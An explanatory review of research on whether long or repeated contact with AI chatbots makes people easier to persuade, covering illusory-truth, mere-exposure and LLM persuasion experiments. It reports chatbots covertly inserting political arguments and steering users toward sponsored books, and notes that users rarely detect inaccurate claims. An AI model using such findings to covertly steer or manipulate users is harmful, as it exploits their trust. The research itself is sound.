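# Does prolonged or repeated exposure to an AI make people easier to persuade?

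## What does it mean to become easier to persuade?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in speeches, advertisements and conversations between people. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a newer source of persuasion, and hundreds of millions of people now use one every week. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue a position tends to move opinion by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Most of those experiments end after one conversation with a chatbot the participant had never used before, but ordinary users return to the same chatbot for months, sometimes for hours at a stretch. Whether that contact makes them less resistant to what the chatbot tells them next is a separate question from whether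 a chatbot can persuade people at all.

There are decent reasons to expect either answer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) points out that a familiar chatbot often uses earlier conversations to tailor its replies, which could make it more trusted and so more persuasive, and that it can return to a theme for weeks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival expectation, that people who keep using an adviser get chances to see where it goes wrong and may learn calibration, which means relying on a source in proportion to how often it is right. One-conversation experiments understate the influence of AI in daily life if growing trust has the larger effect, and overstate it if calibration does.

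### Four kinds of exposure

Exposure, meaning contact with a message or its source, comes in at least four kinds, and each can occur without the others. A single conversation can be long. A person can encounter the same claim repeatedly, from one source or several. A person can have repeated contact with one source on different subjects, which builds a relationship and a record of good or bad advice. And a person can be tired, either from the conversation itself or from something unrelated to AI.

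Using the same source repeatedly is different from seeing the same claim repeatedly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form on Monday, a rash on Tuesday and a used car on Friday may never see the same claim twice. A person who passes forty posters with the same slogan sees one claim many times but has no conversation. Findings about repeated slogans may therefore be a poor guide to how repeated chatbot use affects people.

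Repeated exposure can also strengthen some reactions to an AI system while weakening others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials in which researchers adjusted how strongly an AI system sought a social and emotional bond with its users. With repeated exposure, users found the bond-seeking systems somewhat less appealing, but their distress at separation and their wish for future companionship grew. None of these reactions measures how easily the system could change a user's mind.

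### Susceptibility and accumulated persuasion

Susceptibility is how far a given new message moves a person. Accumulated persuasion is the total shift that past messages have left behind, and it can grow while susceptibility stays flat or falls. A small formula makes the difference visible:

S(n) = r × S(n−1) + d(n)

Here S(n) is how far the person's view after the nth conversation has moved from where it started, so S(0) is zero. The fraction of the earlier shift that remains at the next conversation is r, and d(n) is the shift that the nth conversation adds. Suppose half remains each time, so r = 0.5, and we measure agreement on a 100-point scale. If each conversation adds 3 points, the total shift after the second is 0.5 × 3 + 3 = 4.5 points.

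| Pushes from three conversations | Shift after the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Growing: 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.75 |
| Shrinking: 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.75 |

All three totals rise after the second conversation, so a researcher who surveyed opinion only after the first and second would see persuasion increase in every row. But the person becomes easier to persuade only when the pushes grow. With constant pushes, the person reacts to every conversation the same way, and the total approaches 6, the level at which the loss between conversations cancels the next push. With shrinking pushes, the person becomes harder to persuade with each conversation, though the total does not fall until the third.

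Measured values of r vary considerably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a political conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up after five to ten months and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size. If people lost 60% of the shift every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The two studies used different AI models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that opinion slides back quickly at first and then more slowly, and that a single fixed r is a simplification. r also depends on the time between conversations, and could be close to 1 for someone who talks to a chatbot daily. At r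 = 0.9, constant pushes of 3 points would add up to almost 30 points without the person becoming any easier to persuade.

An effect that merely persists can also look as if it grew during the gap. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), an index of how far participants had moved towards the chatbot's side on moral questions rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two went from 0.107 to 0.128. In a sample of about fifty people, that change looks more like an effect that held than one that grew.

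### A test that would isolate susceptibility

Comparing how far the first and tenth conversations shift a person's opinion is not enough to show whether the person has become easier to persuade, because the shift, d(n), can change even if their resistance doesn't. The tenth message may be better than the first, or the person may already agree so strongly that there is little room left on the scale.

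Researchers can test whether exposure to an AI changes susceptibility by randomly assigning people to be exposed or not, then giving both groups the same new message, preferably on a subject the earlier exposure didn't cover. The difference in how far the two groups' opinions move is the change in susceptibility. Withholding the message from a random part of each group also lets researchers subtract any opinion change that would have happened without it. Suppose exposed people move 6 points with the message and 1 without it, while unexposed people move 5 points with it and 0 without it. The message moved both groups by 5 points, so exposure did not change susceptibility.

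The study by Jones and colleagues comes closest to this design. Each participant had four conversations with an AI adviser about reasoning questions, and the adviser was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. In a fifth conversation, the adviser disputed the participant's own answer, and the main measure was whether it persuaded them. Because everyone had four earlier conversations, the study can be used to test how an adviser's good or bad record affects later persuasion, but not how the amount of contact affects it.

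In the first version of the same experiment, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 35% of the participants it disagreed with in the fourth conversation and 61% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues think this increase probably came from the choice of questions, rather than from participants becoming easier to persuade. The experimenters had chosen questions on which participants felt sure for the first four conversations and unsure for the last.

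Even a long field experiment may not measure whether people become easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues had 3,160 people use a purpose-built chatbot. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks inserting arguments about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, into conversations about other things (stealth persuasion). At the end, some of those who had used an unmodified version had one conversation openly devoted to arguing a position on the same policy (overt persuasion), while the stealth group chatted about autumn. The experiment can therefore compare how eight weeks of hints and one open argument each affected opinion. But no one received both, so we don't know whether the hints would have made the open argument work better or worse.

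A different weakness affects studies that repeat sessions without an unexposed group, because they can't cleanly estimate how earlier sessions affect later ones. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each held four weekly conversations with one AI model on one topic, and rated after each conversation how much it had changed their opinion. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so the data allow comparisons between models. But everyone had all four conversations in the same order, so any trend across them might come from practice with the questionnaire or from events in the news. The final group is also a select one, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished the four weeks.

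Comparing heavy users of a chatbot with light users is a poor substitute for an experiment, because people choose how much they use it. Someone who finds its answers convincing will probably come back more often, so heavy users may have been easier to persuade before they started using it heavily. They may also have more free time, or weaker opinions on the issue in question. Statistical adjustment helps only with the differences that researchers measured.

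Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the people who had used their platform most before the arguments began, though they could not statistically distinguish most such differences between subgroups from chance. The arguments were randomly assigned within each subgroup, but heavy use was not, so the larger effects cannot be attributed to it. In another comparison, the effect was about three times the average among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. Membership in that group depended on people's own behaviour during the experiment, and Velez and colleagues explicitly warn that such estimates should not be treated as causal.

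No study has yet directly tested whether more contact with an AI makes people easier to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects of a single conversation.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Two units recur in this research. The first is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing a shift by the SD makes results from a five-point scale comparable with results from a 100-point scale. The second is the percentage point, which researchers use for two different things. In both Hackenburg studies it means a shift in average agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, while Velez and colleagues use it for the share of people who would switch their vote.

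In their experiment, the one overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved it by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points. They then treated one question as a ballot, counting outright support as a yes and every other answer, including neutral, as a no. The overt conversation raised the yes vote by 21 percentage points, and the stealth persuasion raised it by 1. Half a point is about an eighth of the length of a five-point scale, so the overt conversation would score around 12 by the Hackenburg convention. The ballot figure is larger because it counts people who moved from neutral to support, which can take only a small change in opinion.

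Studies can report effects in the same unit but measure different outcomes. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies using Hedges' g, which expresses effects in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. Some of the studies measured changes in attitudes, others intentions, others how often people went along with an answer, and one used readers' ratings of how effective a message seemed.

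### Going along and believing

Compliance is going along with a request or an answer, with or without believing it. Internalisation is coming to believe it. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman separated the two in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) and put a third process, identification, between them. In identification, a person accepts influence for the sake of a relationship with its source.

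Kelman told them apart by testing whether agreement lasted without the influencer. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes the original experiment, in which Black first-year college students heard one of four taped interviews about the 1954 Supreme Court decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as powerful, attractive, credible or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on surveillance, agreement with the attractive speaker depended on having the speaker in mind, and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

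Pressure can make people express more agreement while changing their attitudes less. In Kelman's doctoral research, schoolchildren heard a talk on comic books that went against their views and then wrote essays. Strong encouragement and an assured reward for agreeing produced the most agreement in the essays, but children with a freer choice changed their attitudes more. Similarly, someone who says yes because a long session has worn them down may still believe what they believed before.

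In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tried to check whether people steered by a chatbot were merely complying. They let 2,012 readers pick an e-book. When a chatbot actively pushed sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, against 22.4% with an ordinary search page. The researchers then offered a dollar in place of the book, reasoning that people who had merely complied would give up the book. Readers in the chatbot group kept their book about as often as the others did. After the researchers revealed the steering, the share keeping the book fell by roughly five percentage points. This is decent evidence against pure compliance, but most people in every group took the dollar, so few of them can have cared much about the book.

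### Two routes to a changed mind

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out the elaboration likelihood model of attitude change in 1986. Elaboration is the effort a person puts into thinking through an argument. People with the motivation and ability to do this take the central route and weigh the argument on its merits. People who lack either take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the source seems expert or likeable, or how many arguments there are. Petty and Cacioppo held that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and resist counter-arguments better.

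Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* cites Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Critics still doubt that the model's two routes are distinct processes, and complain that it is flexible enough to fit almost any result. One finding from AI research fits the model poorly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggested that an AI's long, rapid messages might give people less chance to argue back, in which case the effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders. But about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans' effect, though what remained of the human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

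According to the model, whether exposure makes people easier to persuade depends on the quality of the argument. Tiredness reduces people's ability to think a message through, so it should make weak arguments more persuasive and may well make strong ones less so. Long acquaintance with a source can lead people to trust it and rely on that trust instead of examining its arguments. Repetition gives people more opportunities to examine what they hear, which should favour strong arguments over weak ones, at least until they get bored.

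## Does repeating a claim make it more believable?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even when no argument supports it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible but unfamiliar to most college students, such as the true claim that lithium is the lightest of all metals and the false claim that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest of the marsupials. Participants did the ratings three times, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated in every session and others not. Their confidence that the repeated statements were true rose for both true and false statements, while their ratings of the others did not change.

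Most later experiments use a shorter procedure. Participants first read statements while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies of this kind. On average, people's truth rating of a statement rose by about 0.4 SD between their first and second encounters, and at the final test they rated repeated statements about 0.5 SD higher than new ones.

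A newer estimate is somewhat lower. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated the gap between repeated and new statements at 0.37 SD. This is the effect of a single earlier exposure, because they excluded experiments that showed a statement more than once before the test. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41). It was 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims, but that figure is based on only 12 estimates.

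### Why familiar claims seem true

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. A statement is easier to read the second time. People have learned that true things are often easy to process because they fit with what is already in memory, so they treat ease as a sign of truth and overlook that repetition made the statement easier to read. Researchers can produce the same effect without repetition by printing a statement in a more legible font or having someone with an easily understood accent read it. They can also reverse the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood.

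Response times fit this account, though they suggest that ease of processing is only part of the explanation. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated material faster, but also lean towards answering "true" for it. A different theory emphasizes memory. Reading that the capybara is a marsupial strengthens the link between the two ideas in a person's mind, so the statement fits better with what they remember when they see it again. The two explanations are compatible, since a better-connected idea is also easier to process.

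Believing a statement more after hearing it repeated can be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which doing so makes people's beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth. If a source's errors are random, it is unlikely to make the same one twice, so a statement it repeats is more likely to be true than one it has made only once. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time someone asks, and in that case hearing the answer again is no evidence that it is true.

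### Does knowing better help?

Repeating a statement can make it seem truer even to people who know it is false. Fazio and colleagues found this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), using statements that contradicted what participants knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition works only on statements whose truth people can't judge for themselves, so that hearing twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth would not convince anyone who knows that the Pacific is larger.

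They also compared two models of how people reach an answer. In one, people search their memory first and rely on fluency, or how easy the statement is to process, only if they find nothing relevant. In the other, people answer "true" if the statement is easy to process and search their memory only if it isn't. The second model fitted the data better, which suggested that people often fail to use knowledge they have.

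*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that part of the work. The researchers fixed a technical flaw in the knowledge-first model, reanalysed seven existing data sets and found that no model fitted clearly better. They then ran an experiment with 198 people in which some of the false statements were very implausible. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 SD for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones, and this time the knowledge-first model fitted much better. In a second experiment, a helpful hint before each statement made people far more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. So people probably do rely on knowledge first when they can retrieve it, but repetition still shifts some of their answers.

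Studies of subjects more important than trivia have found similar results. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* is one example. A review by Udry and Barber (2024), *The illusory truth effect*, reports the effect for fake news headlines and conspiracy beliefs, and notes that people are also more willing to share headlines they have seen before.

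Judging whether a claim is true when first reading it seems to protect people from the effect of repetition better than knowing the subject does. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.47 SD when people had first read the statements passively, but only 0.10 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, when they had judged whether each one was true. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, also found no effect in people who had focused on accuracy, whether the surrounding context contained a little advertising or a lot. However, some of the experiments that Ye and colleagues cite suggest that the protection wears off after about two days.

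General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Signs that a particular statement was false did help, so much that people rated repeated statements as slightly less believable than new ones. Someone skimming a chatbot's answer for a usable paragraph is probably more like the passive readers than the people who were checking. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes resembles the general warning.

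### More repetitions, and more time

Few researchers had tried more than three repetitions before *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021). Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants rated those statements and some new ones from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful).

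| Earlier exposures | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, first experiment (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Average rating, second experiment (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, one earlier exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next twenty-six together raised it by another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the number of exposures adds roughly the same amount, so each single exposure adds less than the one before. None of the differences beyond nine exposures was statistically significant. The later gains were probably too small to detect in an earlier experiment, in which people judged the same statements in six sessions, and this may be why only the first repetition seemed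 to matter there.

When each repetition of a claim increases people's belief in it by less than the one before, belief keeps growing, but people aren't becoming easier to persuade, at least of that claim.

The samples were small and the sessions tedious. In the second experiment, participants made more than 400 ratings in about an hour. Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom made the effect larger, because the effect tends to be stronger when people engage less with a statement. If so, repetition might work well in long sessions where people pay little attention.

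The effect also fades. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had people sort 64 trivia statements by topic, then rate how true they were, and analysed the ratings of 567 participants. Participants rated a different quarter of the statements immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, each time mixed with new ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones at first, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Even at its largest, the effect only raised the average rating from 4.12, which is close to undecided, to 4.80.

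Dechêne and colleagues had found no decline over time, but they mostly compared studies with different participants and tasks. Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at every interval, so their evidence is better. The decline they found also counts against the idea that people forget where they met a statement and later credit it to a better source, because that would make the effect grow with time. The effect was largest in the immediate test, when people were most likely to notice the repeats, so just noticing the repetition seems to offer little protection.

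The effect of repetition shrinks by more than half within a week, so maintaining it takes further repetition. Hassan and Barber expect repetitions to work better when they are spread out than when they come all at once, and they mention preliminary results from their laboratory that are consistent with this. Someone who sees the same claim over many days of using a chatbot could therefore come to believe it more than a study participant who sees it nine times in an hour.

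### Liking rises, then falls

Repetition can also make people like something more. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1968 that mere exposure is enough to do this, without any reward or argument. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he drew on three lines of evidence: people judge common words more favourably than rare ones, tend to be attracted to those they have more contact with, and like music more once it is familiar. The first few exposures make the most difference to liking, as they do to belief.

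Unlike the truth ratings, liking rises to a peak with repeated exposure and then declines, according to a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves by Montoya and colleagues. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. Hassan and Barber, who cite this work, put the peak at about 62 exposures. Their own experiment stopped at 27, so they could not rule out that belief would also have declined with more repetition.

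### Arguments and advertisements

Trivia statements and neutral images give people little to argue with, whereas a chatbot trying to persuade someone usually offers reasons. In a 1979 experiment, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded case for higher university spending one, three or five times. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but lower again after five. The students also listed their thoughts, which included fewer objections after three hearings than after one, but more again after five.

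Researchers often explain such curves with a two-factor account that goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. Anything new is a little uncertain and takes some effort, so people respond to it more warmly as they get used to it (habituation). Tedium builds up at the same time. At first, habituation outweighs tedium and the response improves. Later, there is little unfamiliarity left to remove, but each repetition is still boring, so the response gets worse. With an argument, the early hearings also help people follow the case, while the later ones give irritated listeners time to find fault with it.

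Advertising researchers call the rising phase wear-in and the falling phase wear-out. Schmidt and Eisend's meta-analysis *Advertising Repetition* (2015) found that attitudes in experiments are most favourable after about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure. The meta-analysis also found that repetition improves attitudes more when people are not very involved and when the exposures are spaced out, according to New Neuromarketing's summary, *Want to get your brand ‘on top of mind’*. Ten is therefore not a fixed limit, and an advertisement that people half notice over several months may well wear out later than one they have to watch ten times in a laboratory.

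People may turn against a repeated message because it bores them or because they start to wonder why they keep hearing it. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, which makes very small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. In the researchers' statistical model, repetition made the claim itself more believable, but it also lowered belief by making readers see the interview as an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less. Psychologists call this resistance to felt pressure "reactance".

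### Why the curves differ

There is no single number of repetitions at which a message wears out, because the answer depends on what researchers measure.

| What people judged or did | Material | Pattern as repetitions increase |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Trivia statements | Rises fast, is nearly flat after 9 exposures, has not fallen by 27 |
| Liking | Mostly neutral, unfamiliar things | Peaks at about 62 exposures, then falls |
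| Attitude | Advertisements | Peaks at about 10 exposures |
| Recall | Advertisements | Still rising at the 8th exposure |
| Agreement | A recorded argument | Higher after 3 hearings than after 1 or 5 |

A likely reason is that tedium affects some of these outcomes more directly than others. Boredom is part of the experience people report when they say how much they like something. Agreement with an argument depends on the thoughts people have while hearing it, so it falls when they start to think of objections. Ratings of whether trivia statements are true depend heavily on how easy the statements are to take in, and a boring statement can still be easy. People can also remember messages that bore them, just as they remember jingles they dislike. Someone can therefore be tired of a message and still find it truer than they did at first.

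The rows use different material, however, so the table can't show how much of the contrast comes from the outcome alone. Koch and Zerback's experiment is a reason for caution, because repetition also lowered truth ratings once people saw it as an attempt to persuade them.

### Does rewording prevent wear-out?

Posters and television advertisements repeat a claim word for word. A chatbot writes each reply anew, so it usually makes the same point in different words. It can also fit the point to whatever the user is talking about.

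Rewording does not seem to weaken the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.63 SD when the repeated statement was reworded but kept its meaning, and 0.36 SD when it was identical. Only 16 of the 366 estimates involved rewording, though, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Repetition does not make statements more believable when they reuse the same ideas but connect them in conflicting ways.

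The boost can extend to statements people have never read. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, studied conclusions that people might draw by combining statements they had seen, such as inferring "A is larger than C" from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C". Participants rated such conclusions as truer than new statements, even when the original statements did not support them. A chatbot might therefore make a conclusion more believable by repeating only the premises.

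None of this shows that rewording prevents wear-out. The average from Ye and colleagues comes from experiments with one earlier exposure, which is too few for anyone to get bored. On the two-factor account, varying the wording should slow the build-up of tedium and move the peak to a later exposure. It would do less to prevent reactance. It would help there only if it kept people from noticing the steering, because someone who notices that a chatbot has steered five conversations towards the same policy can object even if the wording changes.

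A direct test would give people the same claim ten or more times, either verbatim or reworded by an AI, and measure belief, liking and suspicion separately. It would also vary whether people think the claims come from an AI or a person. Ye and colleagues did not compare AI with human sources, so we can't tell from their average whether repetition increases belief in a chatbot's claims more or less than in a person's. But the effect has appeared in experiments with many kinds of source, including some that participants had been told were unreliable, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot's claims to be an exception.

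### From a repeated claim to a new one

Repetition would make people easier to persuade in general only if it changed how they respond to claims they haven't encountered before. Zhou and Ding's results suggest that it does this for closely related claims. It might affect a wider range of claims by changing what people think of the source.

The evidence is mixed. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments on whether seeing a source's statements repeatedly makes people find it more credible, and concludes that it does. If this holds for chatbots, hearing one claim often could make a user more likely to accept the next. But Koch and Zerback's readers trusted the speaker less as the number of repetitions increased. Perhaps repetition makes a source more credible until people decide that it is trying to persuade them. If so, a chatbot that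 users see as a neutral assistant could repeat itself for longer than an advertiser before they began to discount its claims.

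## Does a longer conversation with an AI persuade more?

A longer conversation might persuade more just because it gives an AI time to make more claims and answer more objections, even if the person's resistance doesn't change. The experiments so far fit this explanation fairly well. They are weaker evidence about the effect of length itself, because most either fixed the number of turns or let participants choose when to stop, and most of the conversations lasted about 15 minutes or less.

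### One message or a whole conversation

The largest comparison comes from the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In it, 42,357 people in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models about a political issue, some of them more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position before and after talking with a model instructed to argue for it. They had to complete two turns (a turn is one message from each side) and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, even though the pay was the same however long they stayed.

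Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to talk with a model and others to read a single 200-word message from the same model. In the later version of their paper, a message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation moved it by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. The paper reports the gains from conversation as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is closer to 48% of 6.1.

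Because people were assigned at random, we can be confident that offering them a conversation persuaded them more than giving them a short message. But the people who had conversations also read more text, spent longer on the issue and got answers to their own points, and any of these could have produced the difference.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation had little or no advantage over a single message. They ran two experiments in the US with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, either in a single message or in a six-turn conversation. Opinions moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and a generic message did about as well as a conversation.

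The difference most likely comes from what the conversations contained. To isolate the effect of interaction, Argyle and colleagues checked that the AI made the same argument in conversations as in single messages. One-sentence summaries of its arguments were similar in both formats. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not hold the argument constant, so their conversations could include claims that would not fit in a 200-word message. A one-sentence summary is a crude check, though, and the conversations in the American study may still have contained more facts than the messages did. None of those conversations lasted more than a few minutes.

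The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues measured effects that were less than half as large overall. A gain of 41% to 52% on an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be between 1 and 2 points, and their experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain of the same relative size. But their estimates showed no tendency for conversation to persuade more, and in some comparisons the single message did better.

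### More turns, more claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think some AI conversations persuade more than others mainly because the AI makes more fact-checkable claims in them. They call the number of such claims "information density", but it is a total rather than a rate, so a longer conversation will usually have a higher density.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions.

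However, the number of claims was not itself randomly assigned, and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or how directly it argues. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but plausible values ranged from 0.05 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

AI conversations seem to persuade less when the AI spends its turns on something other than argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested deep canvassing, in which the AI first draws out the person's views and listens to them. This persuaded people less than simply instructing the AI to be persuasive. Argyle and colleagues had one version of their chatbot use motivational interviewing, asking questions to help participants persuade themselves without adding any arguments. This version had the weakest and least consistent effects, even though its conversations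 lasted six turns, like those in which the AI argued directly. Time in contact with an AI is also a poor predictor of persuasion, since one overt conversation in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of hints.

An AI can learn more about a person in a longer conversation, but using that information to tailor its case seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some cases personal details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring a single message to personal details.

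### An AI slowed to human speed

The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether AI persuades by giving information or by wearing people down. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. In the first experiment, the AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested an AI limited to roughly a debater's message length and writing speed.

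| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Average delay before a reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Average turns | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Approximate words per conversation | 1,900 | 350 | 280 |
| Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI | – | 4.2 points less | 4.1 points less |

The word totals in the table are the average message length multiplied by the average number of turns. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under 2 points.

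The restricted version of the AI persuaded people less than the unrestricted one, which counts against fatigue as the main explanation, at least in conversations of this length. If the AI had persuaded people by wearing them down, the two versions should have done about equally well, because the restricted version's conversations had almost the same number of turns and people spent nearly ten minutes of each one waiting for replies. People also rated the restricted version about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They enjoyed talking to it less, by 6.4 points, whereas we would expect them to enjoy the unrestricted version less if it had exhausted them.

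It does not rule out every kind of overload, since long, instant messages may still have left people less time to think of objections. The researchers changed message length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, persuasion rose logarithmically with the number of claims, just as belief in trivia statements rose with repetition. If this pattern holds within a conversation, each extra turn should still add persuasion, but less than the one before.

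The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. They tied with an AI that made more than twice as many, and did so in fewer turns. Perhaps they chose their claims better or made each one more persuasive.

More claims also give people more to check, and participants were poor at spotting inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

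### How much of the effect lasts

Follow-ups to both Hackenburg studies showed that more than half of a conversation's effect disappears within a month, and most of it within five to ten months. For the later follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 participants. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3.

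The later follow-up was not preregistered. Still, the researchers reasonably argue that an effect detectable months later is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

Changes in behaviour may not last as long. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, but when participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. None of these figures shows whether the extra persuasion from a longer conversation lasts as long as the rest of the effect.

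Many participants in the 2026 study had several conversations, each on a different issue within an experiment, so the data could be used to look for whether people became easier to persuade. The main analysis adjusts for the number of earlier conversations, but it assumes that this number affects everyone equally, including people who had only talked about a neutral topic, so it can't show whether the AI's arguments worked better on people who had heard it argue before.

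### When people choose how long to talk

When participants decide when to stop, as they could in both Hackenburg studies, it is misleading to judge the effect of length by checking whether those who talked for longer changed their minds more.

People who are easier to persuade may also stay in a conversation longer, which could make longer conversations look more persuasive than they are. Suppose half the participants are open-minded about the issue. They move 12 points in the first two turns and stay for nine because they find the discussion interesting. The other half have firm views, move 4 points in the first two turns and leave after three. Long conversations will then show three times as much persuasion as short ones, even though no one's opinion moved after the second turn.

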